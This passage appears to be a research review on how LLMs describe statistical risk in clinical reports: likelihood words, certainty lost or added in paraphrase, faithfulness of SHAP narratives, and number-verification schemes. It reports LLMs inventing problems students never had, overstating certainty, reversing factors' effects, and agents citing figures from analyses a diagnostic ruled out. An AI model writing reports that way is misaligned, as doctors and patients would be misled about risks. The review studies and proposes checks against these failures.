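| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

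GPT-5.4 assigned a single likelihood term to each mode, and its choices hardly varied with the context or the temperature. The other LLMs were much less orderly. All nine scored poorly on uncertainty, mostly choosing moderate terms such as "somewhat certain" whatever the value of k.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the test with m and k stated in the prompt, to check whether the LLMs had done badly because they had to estimate both from a list of 100 values. No LLM improved, although the differences between contexts shrank. The researchers conclude that the LLMs have difficulty choosing the word, not doing the arithmetic.

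They also compared each likelihood term with the midpoint of its reference range. All nine LLMs overstated likelihood on average, but GPT-5.4 did so by only one percentage point. Its average absolute error was 8 points, about what a coarse scale would produce anyway, since values spread evenly across a 33-point range are on average about 8 points from its midpoint. Most of the other LLMs were off by 24 to 41 points.

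### What the calibration score measures

Calibration usually means that the words match the numbers they stand for, but this score measures something else. The researchers took every pair of predictions that had received different terms and counted the pairs in which the stronger term went with the larger number. A tie counted as half. They then reduced the score for LLMs that left some terms unused:

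score = (correctly ordered pairs ÷ all such pairs) × log(terms used) ÷ log 7

Suppose an LLM calls risks of 0.15 and 0.45 "unlikely", and risks of 0.35 and 0.85 "likely". Three of the four pairs are in the right order, and the LLM has used two of the seven terms. Its score is 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.27.

An LLM can get a perfect score with badly chosen words. It would score 1.00 if it called 0.45 "likely", 0.55 "very likely" and everything from 0.65 up "virtually certain", as long as it used the four lower terms in order for the smaller numbers. GPT-5.4's 0.96 is convincing only because its errors were also small in the separate comparison with the reference ranges.

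A low score is just as hard to interpret. An LLM that used only three terms, always in the right order, could not score above 0.56. One that picked randomly from all seven would score about 0.5, which is more than Llama3-8B got for likelihood and more than any LLM got for uncertainty. The reward for variety may also explain why most LLMs scored slightly better at higher temperatures, where they chose less predictably and so used more of the terms. GPT-5.4 ranked first on both tasks even without the reduction for unused terms.

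The uncertainty scores also rely on k alone, although the width of a beta distribution depends on both k and the mode, m. With an m of 0.05 and a k of 150, the standard deviation is 0.019. With an m of 0.45 and a k of 550, it is 0.021. An LLM that judged by spread would rate the second prediction slightly less certain, and the score would count that as a mistake because the second k is larger. When the researchers used the variance instead of k, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54.

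The predictions were also all fairly precise, so it may have been reasonable for an LLM to describe them in similar words. The standard deviation ranged from about 0.016 to 0.07 near a mode of 0.5, and was even smaller nearer to 0 or 1. The example prompt contains a single list of values, so an LLM could not tell from it that a standard deviation of 0.07 was the most uncertain case in the experiment and so needed the strongest term.

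The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 could write a report that distinguishes the two readmission patients, as a doctor would want. If their intervals are 95% intervals, the patient with the narrow interval has a standard deviation of about 0.015, close to that of the most precise mid-range predictions in the study. The other patient has a standard deviation of about 0.14, twice the largest in the study.

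Six of the nine LLMs have 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The low likelihood scores are therefore weak evidence about the LLMs that a hospital would probably use now. Choosing a likelihood term from a fixed list looks close to solved for GPT-5.4, and newer LLMs presumably do at least as well.

### From words back to numbers

Two later studies examined the reverse question of what number an LLM assigns to a word. They reached very different conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

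In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 LLMs to give a probability from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, then compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The LLMs ranked the expressions in the same order as people but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the LLMs and 37 for people. Some people place that word near 0 and others near 50. The averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to about 96 for the LLMs and 85 for people, a difference of around 5 points per word.

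If an LLM chooses words by the same numbers, its readers will underestimate the risk. For example, it might call a 25% risk "unlikely", which a reader might take to mean 20%. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found instead that LLMs overstate likelihood, but they compared the LLMs with official ranges. Petridis and colleagues compared them with ordinary readers, who often give strong words a weaker meaning than the IPCC does. An LLM that calls a 65% risk "likely" overstates it by 18 points relative to the midpoint of the IPCC's range (83%), but describes it accurately to a reader who thinks "likely" means about 65%.

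Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each LLM used probability words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number, GPT-5.4's within 5.0 and Claude Opus 4.5's within 6.6. Llama3-8B's was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Strong LLMs seem to use these words consistently, though a doctor may understand them differently.

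Asking for an explanation usually made an LLM's answers less variable, but it sometimes caused new mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once assigned "impossible" a probability of 90%. An OpenAI open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, assigned "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text.

In the second study, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues, some of whom also developed UProp, built a table of 115 expressions, such as "very likely", with the average probability that people assign to each. They then fitted a second table to GPT-4o's answers to science questions, so that each expression's value reflected how often answers containing it were correct. The value for "very likely" is 0.853 in the human table but 0.355 in the fitted one, and the value for "likely" drops from 0.655 to 0.000.

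Duan and colleagues interpret these gaps as a difference in what the words mean to people and to LLMs. But it is implausible that GPT-4o uses "likely" to mean "impossible". More probably, it rarely used the word in these answers and was wrong when it did. The fitted table can help readers judge how far to trust GPT-4o's answers to quiz questions. On one set of arithmetic problems, it raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.41 to about 0.6. It would be poorly suited to describing a patient's risk, because the doctor interprets "likely" in the ordinary way.

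### Words in free prose

An LLM that writes a report usually has no list of seven terms to choose from. It may also rewrite the same finding several times, first in a log, then a results section and then a summary. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to expressed certainty when an LLM rewrites a sentence. In one example, a radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase dropped the doubt and attributed the space to the disease.

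The study used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. Another LLM, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version of each sentence was more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments agreed with the human average more closely than a typical human judge's did. People disagreed a good deal about these pairs, so many of the changes may be slight.

In the larger LLMs, the paraphrases of radiology sentences changed in certainty as follows:

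| LLM | Certainty changed | Certainty increased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Rewriting a scientific finding as a news story changed its certainty more often, in 46% to 70% of cases for the same three LLMs. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the radiology sentences sounded more certain than the original, and after five successive paraphrases, 40% did. Setting the temperature to zero increased the distortion, so a hospital can't avoid it by making the LLM's output more predictable.

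The rates were much lower when the LLMs rewrote whole radiology reports, with only 2% to 5% of the matched sentences changing in certainty. Belem and colleagues tested only small or older LLMs on this task and checked the scoring less thoroughly, but the result suggests that tests on single sentences may overstate the problem.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found more distortion in longer clinical documents. They marked 9,184 findings in 1,200 documents with the phrase that showed how sure the doctor was, such as "possible" or "cannot exclude". Three LLMs then summarised the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them for patients. Among the findings that remained in the new text, the LLMs kept the original level of certainty in only 34% to 46%. In 38% to 45%, they dropped the phrase and stated the finding plainly.

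These figures probably overstate the loss. The researchers detected certainty with a list of phrases, so a sentence for patients such as "we can't be sure it's pneumonia" could count as a plain statement if its wording wasn't on the list. The three LLMs (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) are also not the strongest available. But Gemini could often recognise a doctor's doubt that it would have dropped from a summary. When Du and colleagues asked it directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time.

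Both studies start from text that already contains words like "possible", whereas a pipeline starts from a number such as 0.40. None of the studies here tests how a current LLM describes such a number in free prose. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) covers newer LLMs, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but examines the probabilities they state as numbers.

### Choosing the word by rule

The simplest remedy is to have a few lines of code, instead of the LLM, look up the risk in a table and insert the matching term, so that 0.40 always becomes "about as likely as not". Anyone can then check the wording. A hospital with a weak LLM would gain most from this, since GPT-5.4 already picks terms much as a fixed table would when it has a list to choose from.

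The code should insert the term after the LLM has finished rewriting the report, or a later paraphrase may change it. The table also needs a rule for overlapping ranges, such as always using the narrowest term that fits. If the interval covers several terms, the report can name the first and last. For example, the patient whose interval runs from 0.15 to 0.70 is anywhere from "unlikely" to "likely" to return.

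A hospital could base its table on how people interpret the words instead of on the IPCC's definitions. That would correct the average misunderstanding, such as the tendency to read "very likely" as about 70%. But readers would still disagree about what each word means, and no table can fix that as long as the report contains only the word.

### Printing the number beside the word

A printed number gives every reader the same information. In the survey of 24 countries, adding the numerical ranges raised the share of people who interpreted the terms as intended from 27% to 40%, and doubled it for the most extreme terms. Most people still misinterpreted the terms, perhaps because they had to combine a familiar word with an unfamiliar range. A particular patient's risk is easier to state, and "40 in 100 patients like this one return within 30 days" leaves less to interpret than "about as likely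 as not (33–66%)".

In a proposal to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) suggested letting authors print a range narrower than the standard one when the data justify it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". The same format suits reports from a risk model. For example, "about as likely as not (40%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 70%)" would also distinguish the two patients whom the phrase alone describes identically.

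Numbers have another advantage over negative words. Juanchich and colleagues found that a stated probability of 10–33% and the phrase "a small probability" both directed attention to the possibility that the event would happen, while "unlikely" did not.

Someone has to check that the printed number matches the computation. Printing the number also doesn't correct a poorly calibrated statistical model, such as the appendicitis model before its scores were rescaled.

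### Instructions and training

Telling an LLM to preserve certainty only partly helps. Belem and colleagues added instructions to their prompts to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged. Averaged over five LLMs, the share of rewrites that altered certainty fell from 64% to 42% for news and from 51% to 40% for scientific paraphrases. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. This removes most of the bias across many reports, but a doctor with one report still can't tell whether its wording is too strong or too weak.

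In the clinical documents, similar instructions raised the share of findings stated with the right level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points. The highest share was 63%, for summaries addressed to other clinicians.

Training could further improve the match between an LLM's hedging words and its uncertainty. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a retraining method whose developers found that it improved this match. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses rewards during training for a similar purpose.

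Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches an LLM to express its own confidence, which is the wrong quantity for a risk report. An LLM that is 99% sure it copied the readmission model's 0.40 correctly might write that the patient "almost certainly has a 40% risk", and a hurried doctor could remember only "almost certainly". To train an LLM to write risk reports, a hospital would need examples that pair a statistical model's estimate and interval with a description that its doctors interpret correctly.

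## Do the stated reasons match the model's reasons?

A doctor who reads that a patient has a 40% risk of readmission will probably want to know why, so some pipelines add a paragraph of reasons. After the statistical model makes its prediction, a separate calculation gives each input a number, usually its SHAP value, which measures how far that input moved this prediction up or down from the average. An LLM then turns the numbers into a paragraph called a SHAP narrative.

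### From a table to a paragraph

SHAP values are easiest to calculate for a model that simply adds up its inputs, as a logistic regression does with its log-odds:

SHAP value = coefficient × (patient's value − average value)

Suppose the hospital expands its invented readmission model to four inputs. Diabetes still has a coefficient of 0.8, and a quarter of past patients had it, so its SHAP value for a patient with diabetes is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. The full table for the 70-year-old might be:

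| Input | This patient | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | yes | 25% yes | +0.6 |
| Admissions in the past year | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Has a follow-up appointment | yes | 50% yes | −0.4 |
| Age | 70 | 65 | +0.1 |

The average score is −1.2. The four SHAP values add up to 0.8, which brings this patient's score to −0.4 and the risk to 0.40, as before. From this table, an LLM might write:

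> The model gives this patient a 40% risk of readmission. The main reason is the three admissions in the past year, followed by diabetes. The patient's follow-up appointment suggests that the doctors were worried and raises the risk further. The patient's age, 75, adds a little.

The paragraph reads well but contains three errors. There is a rank error because diabetes has a larger SHAP value than the earlier admissions, a sign error because the appointment lowered the prediction, and a value error because the patient is 70. The sign error is probably the most harmful, since it presents the one factor in the patient's favour as a cause for concern.

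*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposes a way to measure these errors automatically. A second LLM extracts the rank, sign and value that the narrative gives for each input, and an ordinary program compares them with the table. Rank, sign and value accuracy are the shares of each that match. The paragraph above scores 0.50 for rank, because swapping two inputs puts both in the wrong place, and 0.75 each for sign and value.

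### Letting an LLM correct its narratives

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used this comparison to correct explainable AI (XAI) narratives as well as score them. The researchers trained a random forest on each of five datasets (exam results, football awards, credit risk, diabetes and stroke) and picked 20 cases from each. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a short narrative for every case, covering the four inputs with the largest SHAP values. It did this four times, and the researchers kept the least accurate of the four sets of 100 narratives to leave room for improvement.

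In the simplest design, the program reports which inputs have errors and the type of each error, but not the right answer. The LLM then revises the narrative with the SHAP table in its prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of narratives with a detected error fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did better with more explicit feedback, finishing with 14 unfaithful narratives in the simplest design and 5 when a critic also told it how to fix each error.

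Adding another critic, whose only job was to make the text flow better, undid most of the progress. The two designs that included it finished with 28 and 25 unfaithful narratives, and their rank accuracy ended lower than it started. In one credit narrative, this style critic suggested moving a drawback to the end so that all the favourable factors came together. In the invented example, the same advice would put age ahead of the follow-up appointment, and a reader would assume that age mattered more. The style critic also sometimes suggested reversing an input's effect because the opposite sounded more sensible. However, these two designs kept revising narratives that were already faithful, while the others stopped, so the extra revisions may account for part of the damage.

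An LLM can raise a narrative's value accuracy by deleting a wrong number, because He and Martens count a missing value as correct. They do this because a narrative may reasonably say "many" instead of giving a number. If the paragraph above said "advanced age" instead of 75, its value accuracy would rise from 0.75 to 1.00. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' original formula leaves missing values out of the calculation. A narrative that describes three inputs vaguely and gives one wrong number scores 0.75 under He and Martens's rule and 0 under the original one.

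The extracting LLM also makes mistakes. One football narrative listed its factors in the right order but said that ball possession "slightly" helped and that shots on goal gave a "minor" boost. It isn't obvious from those words which factor mattered more, and the LLM extracted the wrong ranking, so the program reported an error in an arguably faithful narrative. Rank accuracy for the same 100 starting narratives ranged from 0.847 to 0.922, depending on the extracting LLM and the run.

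He and Martens had five LLMs extract the claims and vote. This left Claude with one unfaithful narrative in the simplest design, but it made DeepSeek's results worse in several designs. In 13 of 18 cases where the vote went wrong, DeepSeek had extracted the claims correctly but the other LLMs had outvoted it. The researchers did not check whether the extracting LLM missed real errors, because an earlier test had found no such misses. The final count of 3 is therefore approximate.

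The same extraction step guides the revisions and scores the result, so an LLM can improve its score by making its text easier to extract. Some of Claude's revisions did this by adding phrases such as "the second most impactful factor", which probably help human readers too.

### Errors that affect some groups more

LLMs tend to make sign errors when a SHAP value contradicts common sense. In one case from He and Martens, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the LLM described it as a disadvantage. A surprising sign can indicate a fault in the data or the model, and an LLM that reports the expected sign instead hides that evidence from the reader.

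*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tests whether such errors affect some social groups more than others. It uses 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission, areas in which people may have a legal right to an explanation. The predictive models did not use attributes such as sex, age, race and health. Five LLMs wrote the narratives with these attributes visible, hidden or swapped for different ones.

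When the attributes were visible, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right sign for 98.6% of inputs, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. In 86% of all sign errors, the LLM presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, having one to five years of work experience counted in employees' favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience, so the LLM gave the right sign for the most important input to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. This gap seems to have been caused by the employees' work histories rather than any reaction to their sex. In a similar comparison by age, changing the stated age of younger employees made almost no difference.

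For some students, none of the three inputs that the LLM had to explain was unfavourable. In these cases, two LLMs invented problems and told students who had never failed a class that they had struggled in the past.

The LLMs also mentioned attributes that the predictive model had never used. GPT-4o mini brought up the health of 27.9% of the students in poorer health and 1.8% of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although it was told in the prompt that the predictive model hadn't used health. This error wouldn't lower the accuracy scores, because a correctly copied health rating counts as a correct value.

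Stronger LLMs had a different problem. When explaining law school rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated that race and gender had played no part in 38% of the narratives for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their rate fell to 10%. The statement is true, but it takes up space in a narrative limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 14.7% of the less important inputs when race was visible and 28.0% when it was hidden.

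Hiding the attributes removed most of the unnecessary mentions but not the sign errors. Results differed significantly between groups except when the attributes were hidden and the LLM was Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most accurate. Each dataset had only 100 cases, so smaller differences may remain. Newer LLMs probably make few of these sign errors, but they may still mention irrelevant attributes.

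### What a perfect score leaves out

Rank, sign and value accuracy measure whether the narrative matches the SHAP table. A doctor also needs the table to reflect how the model makes its predictions, and the model to reflect reality.

| Link | What has to be true | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative to SHAP table | The narrative gives the right ranks, signs and values | Extract the claims and compare them with the table |
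| SHAP table to model | The prediction depends on the inputs as the table suggests | Change an input and run the model again |
| Model to world | The inputs are correct, and the predictions fit real patients | Check the records and follow new patients |

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume a correct table. A narrative can score perfectly even if the table is wrong, or if the table is correct but the model is wrong.

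The table reflects the model less closely when inputs interact. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.30 to patients who have both diabetes and an earlier admission, and 0.10 to everyone else. SHAP averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Starting from a patient with neither factor, diabetes adds nothing if it is added first and 0.20 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0.10. The earlier admission also gets 0.10. A narrative that says each factor raised the risk by 10 percentage points matches the table, but removing either factor alone would lower the predicted risk by 20 points.

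*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a model on the model itself. Its method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tries to disprove the doubtful ones. In the main experiment, FAX explained models trained to play Crafter, a survival game. If a draft says that a model made a pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the model again. If the model still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim.

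The researchers then used each explanation to predict what the model would do in altered scenes. The predictions were right 46% of the time with FAX and 17% without the testing step. When the LLM reflected on its draft without running the model, they were right 18% of the time. The LLM was Qwen3-32B, which is fairly small, and a stronger one might design better tests.

On three ordinary tabular datasets, including diabetes and credit risk, FAX had no such advantage. Explanations from an LLM that knew the subject but had no access to the model predicted the direction of the model's response 74% of the time, compared with 70% for FAX and 50% for random guessing. The LLM presumably did well because these models mostly behave as common sense suggests. Its explanations would fail when a model has learned something strange, and a hospital most needs a correct explanation in that situation.

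Recalculating the reasons with a second attribution method is a weaker check than running the model again. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features inside the small language model GPT-2. SHAP and similar methods agreed well with one another but poorly with the measured effects of altering those features. Models of patient records may behave differently.

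The model can also receive wrong data about the patient. If the code misreads "diabetes: yes" as 0, the SHAP value for diabetes becomes 0.8 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.2, and the risk falls to 0.23. The LLM could then write that the patient does not have diabetes and that this lowers the risk. That sentence would get full marks for rank, sign and value. It would also give the doctor a chance to notice the mistake, which the figure of 0.23 alone would not. This is a good reason to include the input values in the narrative and to avoid a score that rewards leaving them out.

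A correct record doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. SHAP values for the uncorrected appendicitis model would fully explain a score of 0.50 but wouldn't show that the score was about ten times too high.

A SHAP value describes how the model uses a feature, not what causes readmission. Patients with a follow-up appointment may return less often because they have more support at home, in which case the appointment itself might do nothing. The −0.4 therefore doesn't show what would happen if the hospital cancelled the appointment.

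### Readable reasons and invented causes

Few patients or loan applicants could make much use of a table of SHAP values. According to Van den Bulck and colleagues, earlier studies found that lay people preferred narratives to the raw values and understood them better. But Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues point out that such surveys measure what readers like, not whether the narratives are accurate.

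Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that an explanation should be a connected story with causes and effects, not just a list of SHAP values in sentence form. One of their scores measures how causal a narrative sounds by rewarding phrases such as "as a result", "due to" and "therefore", but it doesn't check whether the causes are real. Doubling the share of such phrases, with nothing else changed, quadruples the score.

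Their own example shows the risk. In a narrative about a loan applicant, the model "starts by looking at" the size of the loan, and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. The narrative has every rank, sign and value right, but it describes a sequence that isn't in the SHAP values, which add up to the same total in any order.

LLMs also add causes because researchers ask for them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told the LLM to suggest briefly why each input might matter, and He and Martens based their prompts on those instructions. In one of the resulting football narratives, the LLM wrote that a team's 22 fouls hurt its chances of an award, "likely reflecting a lack of discipline". The SHAP table contains the fouls but nothing about discipline. The researchers call such additions assumptions and leave them out of the accuracy scores, so a narrative could score 1.00 even if every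 cause in it were invented. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable assumptions by using an LLM to measure how improbable their wording was. He and Martens repeated this and found the results uninformative.

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) goes further in adding outside knowledge. The system predicts which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, using 18 clinical measurements and information from SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of medical terms and their relationships. Combining the two raised the AUROC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77 across four types of predictive model. An LLM then writes an explanation from the SHAP values, the patient's notes and a collection of medical facts.

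The explanations scored 0.807 on average, compared with 0.558 for a plain-text list of SHAP values. Another LLM gave these scores, not clinicians, and the 30 explanations all used the same fixed patient data. The separate scores show where the improvement came from:

| | List of SHAP values | NEURON's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
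| Helps the reader make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |

NEURON's explanations were much more readable but hardly more faithful. In a separate check, they gave the name, value and direction all correctly for 72% of the inputs they should have covered.

Part of NEURON's prediction can't be put into words. The medical dictionary enters the model partly as 32 numbers with no plain meaning, which the system combines into a single unnamed factor before the LLM writes the explanation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the explanations covered 94% of the weight of the main SHAP values, but that calculation excludes these numbers.

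The paper's example ends with a summary that attributes the patient's low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys. A SHAP table can't supply a diagnosis or show that monitoring would help, though both statements may be medically sound. The prompt also forbids any mention of SHAP or the model's inner workings, so a doctor who reads only the summary can't tell which statements describe the prediction and which come from notes or general knowledge. In some runs, a very small LLM wrote that patients were receiving heart drugs they had not been given.

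Even when an LLM makes the prediction itself, the reasons it gives may not match the reasons behind the prediction. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small LLMs to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. The reasons the LLMs gave often disagreed with SHAP values calculated from their predictions.

A hospital could keep most of the benefit of readable reasons by separating the facts about the prediction from the LLM's medical commentary. Ordinary code can write the sentences about ranks, signs and values, as NEURON already does for its lists of the model's main factors and the patient's measurements. The LLM's commentary can follow under its own heading, with a note that it does not describe how the model reached its prediction. "The appointment lowered the predicted risk" would then come from the table, and any theory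 about why would appear as the LLM's suggestion.

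## How can a summary be checked against the computation behind it?

Ordinary code can write the simplest sentences in a report, but most pipelines leave at least some of the writing to the LLM. The hospital then has to compare the LLM's text with what the computation returned. Numbers are the easiest to check automatically, because a program can look up the right value.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

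LLMs sometimes misquote a number even when the correct one is in their prompt. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, gives the example of an LLM that might report 6% economic growth for the Philippines when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. PCN doesn't prevent this mistake. It controls which numbers the screen marks as verified:

1. The software that supplies the data stores each result as a claim, with an ID, a value, a unit and a description of what the value measures.
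2. The prompt tells the LLM to put every number it takes from the data inside a tag with the claim's ID.
3. A short program, the verifier, looks up that claim and compares its value with the number in the text, using a matching rule that somebody chose in advance.
4. The screen shows a mark beside the number if the two match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

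The table lists four matching rules. In it, v is the number in the text, converted to the claim's unit, and v* is the stored value.

| Rule | Condition | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = v* | 5.7 for a stored 5.7 |
| Rounded | v and v* are equal after rounding to d decimal places | 0.40 for 0.401, with d = 2 |
| Alias | v × s = v*, where s is a permitted scale | "12K" for 12,000 |
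| Tolerance | v is within a set distance of v*, and the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 0.42" for 0.401, with a distance of 0.02 |

The exact rule is often too strict. In Solatorio's demonstration, the stored growth rate was 5.69201612823412%, the LLM wrote 5.69%, and the screen showed a warning. The rounded rule can be too loose because it rounds both numbers. With two decimal places, "39.6%" would pass against a stored 0.401, since both round to 0.40. Rounding only the stored value, to as many places as the text shows, would be safer.

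Solatorio proves that PCN is sound and that it "fails closed". Let t be a number in the text and Π the chosen matching rules, and let R(t, c; Π) be 1 if t matches claim c and 0 if it doesn't. Soundness means that a number gets the mark only if it matches a stored claim:

t is verified ⇒ R(t, c; Π) = 1 for some stored claim c

Failing closed means that any doubt leaves the number unverified:

t has no valid tag, or R(t, c; Π) = 0 for the claim c in its tag ⇒ t is unverified

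The LLM can't fake a mark by typing a tick, because only the verifier's result counts. The check needs one lookup per number, so it takes very little compute. Both properties follow almost directly from how the verifier works, so they hold for any LLM.

The proofs don't cover how often an LLM tags its numbers, and Solatorio gives no measurements of this. If an LLM tags only half of them, readers may get used to seeing correct numbers without a mark and stop noticing when a mark is missing.

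### What the mark covers

The readmission model's output for the 70-year-old with diabetes is 0.401 to three decimal places. If the code misreads the diabetes entry, the output is 0.231. With rounding to two decimal places, PCN would treat the following sentences like this:

| What happened | Stored value | Sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything went right | 0.401 | "The risk of readmission is 40%" | Verified |
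| The LLM misquoted the number | 0.401 | "The risk of readmission is 30%" | Warning |
| The code misread the diabetes entry | 0.231 | "The risk of readmission is 23%" | Verified |
| The LLM chose an unsuitable word | 0.401 | "Readmission is unlikely (40%)" | 40% verified |
| The LLM named the wrong event | 0.401 | "The risk of death is 40%" | Verified |

The 23% passes because the code returned it. In the last two sentences, the verifier compares only the digits and doesn't check "unlikely" or "death". It therefore guarantees that the displayed digits match the stored value, but not that the value is correct or that the words around it are accurate.

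PCN can also correctly verify a figure that nobody should use. Peng and colleagues found that agents often based conclusions on analyses that a failed diagnostic had ruled out. If an agent accurately copied figures from those analyses, PCN would verify them all.

Solatorio warns that readers may take the mark to mean the whole answer is right. A hospital could reduce that risk by labelling the mark "copied correctly from the model" instead of "verified".

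### Letting code insert the numbers

Another way to prevent copying errors is to stop the LLM from writing numbers at all. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, in which the LLM writes the name of a data field, such as "patient.risk", where the number should go. A program then replaces the name with the value. The reader can hover over a number to see which field it came from.

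The LLM can still pick the wrong field, but this was rare. Three of the researchers checked the references in reports on 20 basketball games and judged 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's to be right. When a program searched finished text for values that matched a field, only 35% to 46% of its links were right, probably because many fields in a basketball table hold the same number. SymGen sometimes produced a reference that couldn't be filled in, but this affected at most 4% of the texts in the main writing tests.

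The researchers also asked 60 people to look for errors in basketball reports with and without the links. The links reduced the average checking time by 20%. People were no better at finding errors with the links but felt 5% more confident in their answers, which is slightly worrying.

SymGen has the same gap as PCN, since the LLM could write that readmission is "unlikely" and let the program insert 40%. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly closes this gap with claim-locked reporting. Before the LLM writes anything, code builds a list of the statements the report may contain. Each entry fixes the source, the numbers, the direction of the effect and how strongly the report may state it. Rules then weaken or remove statements that carry a known statistical risk. Code prints the numbers and directions, and the LLM writes only short linking passages.

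Fan and colleagues tested this on clinical-trial results, with reviewers reading 120 reports per method. Among reports of results that had clearly gone up or down, the direction was wrong in 12.0% when the LLM wrote freely and in 14.3% when it chose the fields and code printed them. Claim-locked reporting made no such errors in 116 reports. Its design roughly guarantees this because the list already contained the correct direction, but a wrong direction in the list would also appear in the report.

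The method was also the cheapest of the four whose costs they measured, in a separate test on brain-scan reports:

| Method | Tokens per report | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-locked reporting | 16,700 | 77 seconds |
| LLM writes freely | 26,000 | 112 seconds |
| LLM chooses fields, code prints them | 28,300 | 124 seconds |
| LLM writes, then an LLM checks and rewrites | 61,100 | 295 seconds |

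These costs exclude the work of writing the rules, which each medical field would need to do for itself. The linking passages also need checking. The brain-scan reports still contained an average of 0.75 unhedged strong claims, compared with 2.25 when the LLM chose the fields. For the readmission report, the list could assign "about as likely as not" to 0.401, but the LLM might still add "so there is little cause for concern" in the next sentence.

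### Real numbers in the wrong place

Many finished reports have no tags or field names, so a checker has to search the agent's saved files. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing whether each number in the report appears somewhere in those files is almost useless.

The researchers examined research papers that nine AI agents had written about open scientific problems. They labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were results and most of the rest were settings. The agents' files did not support 53 of the 211 results, although 47 of those 53 numbers appeared in the files with a different meaning. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported a program's running time of 1.57 seconds as a cost multiplier of 1.57. A hospital's agent could similarly report a risk that came from a discarded run or belonged to another patient.

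Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that compares the words as well as the digits:

1. It takes a number from the paper and the words near it.
2. It finds every entry in the result files whose value rounds to that number. Each entry has words of its own, such as its label and file name.
3. It scores how well the two sets of words overlap:

score = shared words ÷ (√(all different words in both sets) × √(words near the number))

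4. It changes the last digits of the number to make up to ten false versions, and scores those too.
5. It certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and no false version scores as high.

Suppose eight different words surround "40%" in a report, and an entry in a result file has three words, two of which also appear in the report's eight. The score is 2 / (√9 × √8) ≈ 0.24, which is high enough to count as a match. The false versions guard against coincidence, because in a file with thousands of similar entries, almost any number would match something with a plausible label.

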